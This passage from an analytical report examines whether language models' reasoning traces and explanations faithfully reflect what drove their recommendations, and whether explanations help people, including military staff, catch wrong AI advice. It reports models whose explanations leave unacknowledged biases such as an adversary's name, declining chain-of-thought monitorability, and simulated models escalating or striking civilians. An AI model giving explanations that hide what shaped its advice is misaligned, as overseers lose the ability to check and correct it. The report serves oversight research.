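METR also repeated the hint experiments with hints that took real work to use, and the traces almost always showed the model working with the hint. Shah and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team's research shifted the field away from the belief that reasoning traces are often unfaithful. They are judging their own influence, but the experiments do support a more favourable view of traces than the 25% figure suggests.

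The two sets of results are compatible, and the brigade's problem contains both kinds of influence. Working out which of three routes can carry enough fuel for a brigade, from figures scattered over ten documents, takes many steps. A model that does this correctly will probably leave the steps in its trace, where a logistics officer could check them. An adversary's name, like a professor's opinion, can sway a model's choice without any written steps. The trace is therefore more reliable about the arithmetic, which the staff can redo from its own documents, than about prejudice, which the staff has no independent way of seeing.

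The advantage may also be shrinking. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with what the company called "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", and that the model can complete a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI also found it considerably better than its predecessors at controlling what goes into its trace, though this doesn't mean that it uses the ability to conceal anything. But the argument from necessity applies only to tasks that a model can't complete without writing out its reasoning, and there are fewer such tasks with each new generation.

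Even when someone reads the trace, it may add little. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna look through transcripts for signs that a model had followed a preference, with and without the model's trace. Including the trace gave a detectable benefit only when the preference had been in the user's message, not when it had come from a tool.

A staff officer usually sees a summary or an after-the-fact explanation. A summary is unlikely to cite a factor that the trace omits, so it will rarely reveal more than the trace, and it may reveal less if the model that writes it drops a line about the adversary as unimportant. An after-the-fact explanation might reveal more, because an officer can ask directly whether the adversary's name mattered, and the model may say yes. But if Herrewijnen and colleagues are right, the model has no record to consult for that reply either, and Claude models rarely disclosed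 their bias in Betley and colleagues' investment test.

### What the military studies tested

Researchers have tested language models on military decisions many times, and several studies collected the models' stated reasons. The best-known studies measured the decisions or described the stated reasons, but did not check whether those reasons had produced the decisions.

The most favourable evidence for written reasoning comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*. They built 136 tactical scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the country names, and asked nine models what to do. Three AI models graded the answers for tactical quality and compliance with the law of war, using checklists written by military lawyers. Five of the nine models could run with or without a reasoning mode. Switching it on raised legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, with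 gains ranging from 2.5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 for the large Qwen3.5 model. Tactical quality rose by only 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1. All three graders were also among the models tested, which risks favouritism, although the checklists left less room for it.

Li and colleagues read the traces to find out why compliance improved. They found models writing out checks before approving a strike, for instance that the target was not a protected site. They concluded that having to write the steps down makes legal limits explicit, and they may be right. The experiment shows that thinking first leads to somewhat more lawful recommendations, but it can't show that a particular written check influenced a particular strike. Li and colleagues also note that the deliberation sometimes did not change the tactical choice. A legal adviser who reads "not a protected site" in a trace would want to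 know whether the recommendation would have been different if the target had been protected. An easy test would be to put a hospital next to the target, run the scenario again and see whether the recommendation changes.

WARBENCH also suggests where model-written explanations could mislead by omission. When the researchers replaced 40% of the tactical information with conflicting reports, Claude Opus 4.6's quality score fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Models tended to pick one version and ignore the other. An explanation built on the chosen version would seem complete, and a commander would have no reason to suspect that a contrary report existed. When information was missing, models often compared troop numbers instead. If the explanation includes this reliance on troop numbers, it is faithful and exposes the weakness of the advice.

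In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 and counted how often the models chose civilian targets. All three did, and they tolerated more harm to civilians as the crises went on. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall states that he evaluates decisions and does not probe internal reasoning. His figures are useful for choosing between models, and using them does not require believing what the models write.

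*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) had each of five models play several nations through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. A later study, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), summarises the earlier results as escalation at the start in every scenario, with no predictable pattern after that. The models often justified their moves by deterrence or the value of striking first, and some of their justifications have been much repeated. GPT-4-Base, the most aggressive model, wrote "I just want to have peace in the world" to explain one nuclear attack.

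That sentence may not reveal the model's motives. GPT-4-Base was the only one of the five models without the training from human feedback that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so it may simply have continued the text with something a character in a story would say. The more sober explanations about deterrence may be imitation too, since the models were trained on a great deal of strategic theory and can reproduce it on request. Rivera and colleagues reported the stated reasons as worrying in themselves, which is fair, because a staff would have to read them, but the reasons don't explain the escalation. If a model writes that it escalated because a rival was arming, a tester could remove the rival's build-up and see whether the model still escalates.

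Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) collects more kinds of text than any of these studies. In his simulated nuclear crises, a model first forecasts what its opponent will do. It then issues a signal and a public statement, chooses an action that may differ from the signal, and writes a private rationale. It must also write a "consistency statement" that relates its action to its forecast. Comparing the signal with the action shows whether a model bluffs its opponent, but not whether its private rationale is faithful, because a model can deceive its opponent and also give its observers reasons that played no part in its choice.

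Another difficulty is that instructions can determine which reasons a model gives. In Payne's instructions for the consistency statement, a model that acts below the level it predicted for its opponent has to explain why this is optimal "given territory balance, military balance, and miscalculation risk". Almost any model will then write about those three factors, whatever determined its choice. Payne sensibly wanted models to reflect on their own predictions. But military staffs use templates too, and a model asked for the logistic, legal and political grounds for a recommendation will give all three, even if it has to come up with some of them after settling on the recommendation.

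Jensen and colleagues came closest to testing faithfulness on foreign policy. They showed that a country's identity can change a model's recommendation. A full test would also have the models explain each recommendation and count how often the explanations cite the country.

### A test for the three plans

A staff, or more likely its contractor, could run both halves on the brigade's request. All the results in this example are invented.

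1. Run the original briefing 200 times, asking for a ranking and an explanation each time. The model ranks the bridge first in 140 runs, or 70%.
2. Replace the adversary's name with another country's, change nothing else, and run it 200 times more. The model now ranks the bridge first in 100 runs, or 50%.
3. Go through the 200 explanations from the first step and count those that give the adversary's identity as a reason for the ranking. There are 10, or 5%.

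The count in the last step has to be strict, because a passing mention of the adversary's name isn't an admission. Nearly every explanation will contain the name, since that country's troops hold the town.

The name has moved the recommendation by 20 percentage points. In every 100 runs of the original briefing, that is, at least 20 put the bridge first and would not have done so under the other name. Only 5 explanations in every 100 cite the adversary's identity. Even if all 5 belong to those 20 runs, 15 are left in which the name changed the recommendation and the explanation didn't admit it:

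$$\text{unacknowledged shift} \geq 20 - 5 = 15 \text{ percentage points}$$

So the explanations leave at least three quarters of the effect unacknowledged. The true figure could be higher, because some of the 5 explanations may come from runs in which the model would have chosen the bridge anyway. The 20 points are also a net figure. If the name switched 30 runs in 100 to the bridge and 10 away from it, it changed 40 recommendations.

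With 200 runs of each version, the estimate of 15 points has a 95% range of roughly 5 to 25. A thousand runs of each would narrow this to about 11 to 19. A tester who ran each version once, as in the original story of the brigade, would learn very little, because with either name the model often picks the bridge and often doesn't.

The tester also needs a control, because trivial changes of wording affect a model's answers. If renaming the operation, which should make no difference, moved the bridge's share by 3 points, a cautious tester would attribute only 17 of the 20 points to the adversary's name. The unacknowledged part would then be at least 12 points.

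Swapping the name may also fail to hide who the adversary is. WARBENCH's scenarios had no country names, yet the three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while none of the nine models refused any from the former Soviet region. Li and colleagues attribute this to the developers' policy filters. Whatever caused the refusals must have responded to something other than the names. If the brigade's briefing describes recognisable equipment and terrain, the model may still treat the enemy as the original country after the swap, and the test will understate how much the enemy's identity matters. Changing the equipment too would avoid this problem, but then the two briefings would differ in ways that ought to affect the plan.

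A shift of 20 points isn't necessarily a fault in the recommendation, since the model may be using real knowledge about how the named army fights. But explanations that leave out the name are still unfaithful.

If the contractor has access to the reasoning traces, it should score them separately from the explanations. Suppose 40% of the traces cite the adversary's identity as a reason, but only 5% of the explanations do. Then the traces already contained much of what the staff needed, and the software didn't pass it on.

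## Do explanations help people notice wrong answers?

Explanations usually don't help people notice wrong answers. They make people more willing to accept an AI's answer, even when it is wrong. The main exceptions are explanations that make an answer much easier to check than to work out, such as a line drawn through a maze. The participants in the experiments behind these findings were civilians, most of them paid online workers, who judged things like exam answers, trivia and product reviews, so trained officers might behave differently.

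### Explanations before chatbots

In many studies done before language models wrote explanations, people decided more accurately when an AI explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in nearly all the studies they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. Using the AI alone would have improved accuracy more, and the explanations may have helped only by getting people to defer to it.

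Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 participants and an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short argument written by an expert for the logic questions.

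On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of its choice reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and law questions, an explanation of the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations helped a little even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes for themselves.

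### Five ways to present an exam answer

Explanations written by language models are much more fluent than highlighted phrases. Palod and colleagues tested how they affect readers who can't work out the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each of them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the advanced entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. Each problem came with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1, and participants had to judge whether it was correct. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

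There were five conditions, with 25 people in each:

- The first group saw only the answer.
- The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace.
- The third saw a summary of the trace, written by another model.
- The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, an after-the-fact argument that the answer was correct.
- The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer.

The main measure is what Palod and colleagues call false trust:

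$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that people judged correct}}{\text{all answers that people judged correct}}$$

If a group endorses 100 answers and 44 of them are wrong, its false trust is 44%. The paper also reports precision, which is the remaining 56%, and recall, the share of right answers that people endorsed. Accuracy is the share of all judgments that were correct, and someone tossing a coin would score 50%.

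| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Some figures elsewhere in the paper differ from these by a point or so, but either way the best groups did only about ten points better than a coin toss.

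False trust depends on how often the AI is wrong, so these figures don't predict false trust in a real system. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half the answers wrong. If people accepted answers at the same rates but only one answer in ten was wrong, false trust would be about 9% with no explanation and 8% with a one-sided explanation.

### Are explanations "persuasive but not informative"?

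Palod and colleagues say that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations get people to accept more answers without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. The first half of the claim holds up fairly well. People who saw a one-sided explanation judged 66% of the answers to be correct, while people who saw only the answer judged 57% to be correct. In fact, 50% were correct.

The second half fits the table less well. An explanation that only persuaded people should raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3.8. The reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. On these figures, the explanations carried some information, and accuracy rose in every group that saw one.

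The paper's text also disagrees with its tables elsewhere. According to the introduction, reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but false trust was highest in the group with no explanation. Palod and colleagues acknowledge this in a note and suggest that people in that group knew too little to judge an answer on its own. The other groups knew just as little, though, so if the difference is real, they must have learned something from the explanations. The paper also says that only people given the two-sided explanation both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the group with no explanation. People given the reasoning summary also did both, by smaller margins.

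However, the sample is too small to show whether one-sided explanations are informative. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so each acceptance rate could be off by about ten points. The 3.8-point rise in accepting wrong answers has a 95% range of roughly -10 to +18, and the 13.6-point rise for right answers has a range of about 1 to 27. An informative explanation would raise acceptance more for right answers than for wrong ones. The difference between the two rises is 9.8 points, with a range of about -9 to +29. These ranges treat all judgments as independent, although each person made eight. It would probably take about 200 people per condition to find out whether the explanations are informative.

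A larger experiment found a similar pattern. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer obscure yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. The rise was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues don't report that the difference was statistically significant. People agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%.

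A fairer summary would be that the explanations are persuasive and perhaps slightly informative. The gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting more right answers, so it offers little reassurance about human oversight. People with a one-sided explanation caught 42% of the wrong exam answers, while people with no explanation caught 46%. In the trivia experiment, the figures were 17% and 22%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but neither experiment showed any sign that a one-sided explanation helps people catch mistakes.

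### Arguments for and against

In the exam experiment, people caught the most wrong answers when they saw the two-sided explanation. They accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, 11 percentage points less than people who saw the one-sided version.

Two-sided explanations probably help partly because they don't push readers in one direction. People who saw both sides accepted 57% of the answers as correct, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but they were better at choosing which ones to accept. The content of the objections may also help. The model that wrote the two-sided explanations wasn't told whether the answer was right and had to argue both ways. In one example, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The case in favour went through the derivation, while the case against could only list slips that somebody might have made, such as getting a sign wrong. A reader who can't solve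 the integral may still notice that the objections are all hypothetical. When the answer is wrong, one of the objections may identify the actual mistake. Palod and colleagues compare this to peer review, in which an editor weighs a referee's arguments for and against a paper. They didn't test which of these mechanisms explains the improvement.

The result is promising but needs to be repeated in a much larger study. In the paper's regressions, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with the two-sided one (p = 0.017). Accuracy was also higher with the two-sided explanation than with no explanation (p = 0.032), although its advantage in catching wrong answers was not significant. But these are among 15 such comparisons, and in a direct comparison of accuracy percentages, the two-sided explanation's 7.3-point advantage over no explanation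 has a range of -2.6 to +17.0.

Another reason for caution is that the reasoning trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided explanation did. In both groups, people accepted right answers about 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but those who saw the trace were more likely to accept either kind. Readers of the two-sided explanation therefore accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones (32%, compared with 25% for readers of the trace). Which explanation is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

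Bansal and colleagues had also tried an early form of two-sided explanation, which highlighted evidence for both the AI's first and second choices. This reduced over-reliance somewhat in their pilot study. In the main experiment, neither this version nor one that highlighted evidence for the second choice only when the AI was unsure made a significant difference to accuracy. Their study was much larger, but it used highlighted phrases rather than written arguments.

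Two-sided explanations may also help some readers and hurt others. Palod and colleagues asked people before each problem whether they could solve it. Among those who thought they could with more time, accuracy was 47% with only the answer and 64% with a two-sided explanation. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80% with only the answer and 62% with a two-sided explanation, perhaps because the objections made them doubt what they knew. The subgroups are small, so these differences may be noise. If they are real, the logistics officer would do better to judge the bridge plan before reading the model's objections to it.

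Herrewijnen and colleagues would go further and have models supply only arguments, leaving the decision to a person. In their medical example, a model sets out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and the doctor chooses. A staff could likewise ask for the arguments for and against each of the three courses of action. It would lose the convenience of a ranking but would have no recommendation to defer to.

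### Missing steps and confident wording

Some faults in an explanation are much easier to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a short text describing a social situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and its reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and put a single kind of error into the rest, then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

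When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% of people said there was an error, and 66% did when it included an invented detail. When it skipped a critical step or premise, only 39% reported an error, compared with 16% when the reasoning was sound. Readers might notice even fewer missing steps in ordinary use, when they are busy and nobody asks them whether there is a mistake.

Readers are worst at spotting omissions, which is worrying for planning staffs because models make this mistake most often. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in the reasoning that models produced without any tampering, as they were in the MA-Bench planning briefs.

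When the researchers added phrases such as "without doubt" and "it is evident that", people were less likely to detect errors, although they didn't report trusting the system more. Surveying officers about their trust in a tool would therefore not reveal this effect.

Park and colleagues also found that people's trust in the system closely followed their agreement with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82), and that people who agreed detected fewer errors. They take this as a sign that people who like a verdict stop examining the reasoning. That may be true, but spotting an error could also lead people to agree less. People weren't ignoring the reasoning completely, since average agreement fell from 4.2 to about 3.5 on a seven-point scale when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail.

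Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, some of it with a planted error. People preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at noticing and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats led to more false alarms, and people trusted them highly but were not very willing to verify them. A software company that chose its display by asking officers what they liked could therefore pick one of the worse formats for finding errors.

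Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long plain traces repetitive and overwhelming, and lost track when the model corrected itself or jumped between ideas. Several resorted to searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

### Do people trust false explanations less?

Explanations help when people can compare several of them, according to *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024). The Pentagon-funded team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. The AI gave different kinds of explanation for its suggestions, and the researchers had told it to misstate its reasons in some of them. People ranked the responses with false explanations lower when they compared several side by side, but when they rated each response separately, they trusted all of them about equally, at nearly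 four out of five.

A commander normally sees one explanation for one recommendation, which is closer to the second situation. However, the experiment measured what people said about trust rather than what they did, and the stakes were imaginary. Sharma and colleagues also did not check whether the ordinary explanations were faithful. They compared a model's ordinary explanations with ones it had been instructed to make misleading, and people may have ranked the misleading ones lower because they were less plausible.

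In the exam experiment, people also said after each problem whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 57% of the reasoning traces. R1 generated the traces while working towards its answers. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards from just the problem and the answer, so it had no information about how R1 got there. R1's traces may not be fully faithful either, but people more often found the one-sided explanations helpful, even though these were less connected to how R1 reached its answers.

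Their reactions to the traces were still useful. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and their judgments were right 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36%, and their judgments were right 67% of the time. A messy or confusing trace seems to have served as a warning. Most people who use commercial models get a tidy explanation written afterwards, which gives no such warning.

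Kim and colleagues produced the trivia explanations in a similar way. They first chose an answer, right or wrong, and then asked ChatGPT why it was correct. So both this experiment and the one-sided condition of the exam experiment tested justifications for answers that the explaining model was given. None of the experiments here compares a faithful explanation with an unfaithful but equally plausible one for the same answer. That comparison would show most directly how unfaithfulness affects readers.

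### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from five maze-solving studies with 731 people, reported by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route as a coloured line. If the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall.

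In small and medium-sized mazes, the line made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes, which take a long time to solve, people accepted wrong suggestions less often when they had the line. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people weigh the effort of each option against its benefit. A person can solve the maze alone, check the AI's suggestion or just accept it, and will tend to accept it unless checking is easy enough to be worthwhile. Following a line through a large maze takes far less effort than solving it, while in a small maze the line saves hardly any effort.

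The other studies support this account. Written directions for the same route ("left, left, up, right") helped no more than showing no explanation, because people had to translate the words back onto the maze. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. This last result gives some hope for military use, where more is at stake, but a reviewer with a hundred more targets to get through is also under more pressure to check each one quickly.

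Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the general claim that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They sorted 29 earlier experiments by whether the explanation made this possible. In the five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people did just as well with only the recommendation and a confidence score. The split is impressive, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known, and knowing that an explanation had helped could have made them more likely to judge it checkable.

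Fok and Weld also dispute the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the advice was right, because nobody can tell that until the outcome is known. They would call reliance appropriate when people defer to whichever party is more likely to be right. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, the person should rely on the AI, even on the rare occasions when it is wrong. That seems a fairer way to judge a commander's decision afterwards. Experimenters can still use the usual definition because they know the answers in advance.

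The trivia experiment also tested a cheap way of checking, by adding three clickable sources to some of Theta's answers:

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Showing people sources alone made them more likely to agree with correct answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers by nearly nine points, which undid most of the benefit. The explanation may have made people feel they didn't need to look further.

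Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the model's answer was wrong, participants got the question right 37% of the time if they clicked on a source, compared with 24% if they had sources but didn't click. They spent about twice as long on questions where they clicked. The people who clicked were probably more careful to begin with, so the sources may have helped less than these figures suggest.

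Explanations of wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves. For example, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. Only three questions had such explanations, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons. Still, the result fits Fok and Weld's theory, because a reader can check a contradiction without looking anything up. More capable models presumably contradict themselves less often, so their explanations would help readers less in this way.

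The studies appear to conflict mostly because explanations were easier to check for the mazes than for the exam problems. Checking the coloured line took much less effort than solving the maze, and the explanation for every wrong suggestion had a visible fault. Checking an argument about an exam problem takes nearly as much physics as solving it, and a high school graduate may see no fault in an argument for a wrong answer.

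Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the person check the answer. In their view, even an explanation made up afterwards is good enough if it proves the answer correct. They accept that faithful explanations help people learn over time what an AI can do. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue instead that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Fok and Weld seem right about mazes, where a line through the maze shows whether the exit is correct no matter how the AI found it. Herrewijnen and colleagues are closer to the truth when the reader can't check the answer, because the reader then relies on the model's judgment and needs to know what influenced it.

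Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the question is which one is nearest. Drawing only the route to the recommended exit doesn't help much, because the reader still has to find the other two routes. Drawing all three would settle the question. The staff could make part of the brigade's problem similarly easy to check. A sentence praising the bridge's short supply lines is of little use, but a table of distances and fuel for all three plans, with the source document for each figure, would let a logistics officer confirm the comparison in minutes. The table would settle only the supply question, because whether the bridge is the best plan also depends on how the enemy will respond, which nobody can look up.

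## Are military personnel less likely to over-trust AI?

They may be, but the evidence is thin. In the one experiment that compared military personnel with civilians, West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians did, but the cadets were also much better at the task to begin with. In another experiment, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI than when it came from human officers. Neither experiment appears to have shown participants reasons written by a language model.

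### Why officers might trust AI more, or less

Time pressure is the most obvious reason to expect more automation bias. The Conversation's *Gaza war* cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that an operator could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Kahn and colleagues write that officers who know their own limits in a fast battle may rely on a machine that is supposed to be more accurate, and that the average officer may know too little about AI to recognise its risks. Experience doesn't reliably prevent the bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

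There are also reasons to expect less over-trust among military personnel. Officers train to make decisions under pressure, and they have a strong incentive to learn where their tools fail, because lives may depend on it. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) points out that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. But an article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes a worry among pessimists that soldiers will take less care to prevent mistakes if they can blame a machine for them.

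Trained crews have both over-trusted and under-trusted automated systems. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents with friendly aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, and three people died. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame both machine and human failures, because an automated aid made an error and the army's established practice was to default to the automated settings. The army had therefore partly taught the crews to rely on the system. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode a system that was right and shot down an airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Neither training nor stress seems to determine which way a crew will err, and famous accidents can't show how common each error is.

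### The aircraft test

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture.

In most of the real rounds, participants gave an answer, then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it, and the advice was right or wrong at random. These combinations made eight conditions. In the ninth, participants received no advice and couldn't change their answer.

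People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the rate depended on their background in AI (knowledge, familiarity and experience). The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot come closer to the right level of trust.

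The rate at which people change their answers can't show on its own whether they over-trust AI, because it includes changes from wrong to right. Someone who ignored all advice would have a rate of zero, but that would be algorithm aversion. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly during practice. Among them, those with more AI background used the AI's advice accurately in nearly 70% of cases, compared with about 50% for those with less.

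How often people changed their answer after AI advice also depended on their skill at the task. Those who got every practice round wrong changed it more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. The skilled group also paid attention to how well tested the AI was, changing their answer about 20% of the time for the tested AI and 16% for the other. The unskilled group responded about equally to both.

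### The cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets in May 2025. The cadets were taking a compulsory international relations course, and a little under half of those invited took part, for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians did. The rates are 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians in the paper's text, but 14% and 23% in its tables, with no explanation of the difference. Either way, the cadets' rate was about 40% lower.

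The cadets were also more sensitive to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it hadn't. For civilians, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group.

Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence, meaning trust that roughly matches a system's record. That is reasonable, since the cadets had no other information about the adviser's quality. But the advice was wrong equally often under both descriptions. The cadets gave it more weight because of a claim about testing that they couldn't check, and a defence contractor could make a similar claim in its marketing.

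Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the advice by comparing the plane's wings and tail with a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
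| "Rejected" right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures account for practice accuracy, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. Their 95% ranges are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times in total.

The last row is much less informative. Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that cadets were as prone to algorithm aversion as civilians, and that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. However, the 516 and 1,592 rounds seem to be all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the participant already agreed with the AI. For the 236 cadets, five easier rounds each with AI advice in 44% of them would give about 519 rounds. If so, a cadet who correctly answered "friendly", saw that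 the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected right advice.

The totals support the same conclusion. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, or roughly 258 for the cadets, and the paper counts 229 rejections. It's unlikely that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations on a task they were good at. Most of these "rejections" were probably agreement, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether cadets are averse to AI.

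### Is it training or skill?

The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, which is about what people would get by guessing between two answers. A person who is guessing loses no accuracy by deferring to an AI. Deferring may even be sensible by Fok and Weld's standard, under which people should defer to whoever is more likely to be right. So some of the civilians' apparent automation bias may have arisen just because they couldn't tell the planes apart.

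The adjusted figures are meant to account for differences in skill, and the gap between the groups remains after the adjustment, which is evidence that something besides skill contributed to it. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment is probably incomplete. In the much larger nine-country survey, skilled civilians changed their answers less often than unskilled ones and paid more attention to how well tested the AI was. Cadets differed from civilians in the same two ways.

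In one respect, though, the headline figures understate the cadets' resistance. Wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets' first answers were probably right more often. If both groups were as accurate in the easier rounds as they were during practice, wrong advice led cadets to abandon about 11% of their right answers and civilians about 35%. These numbers are rough, because both groups were presumably less accurate with a ten-second limit.

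*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when these are demonstrably incorrect. That is far higher than the 18% and 8% who changed their minds. Studies that count all agreement with wrong advice will find far more "bias" than studies that count only changed minds, which may explain part of the gap. Under the same assumption, about 48% of the civilians' first answers would have been wrong anyway, and would have matched the AI's wrong advice. Adding the 18% who changed their minds gives 66% whose final answer agreed with it. The equivalent figure for cadets is about 31%.

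Brittain-Hale and Soldaat make a stronger point when they describe automation bias as a habit that builds up over many decisions. A survey with a median length of 12 minutes can't show what a year of using Maven does to an officer, and an AI that is wrong half the time gives people little reason to form the habit. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If so, the danger may grow as the models improve.

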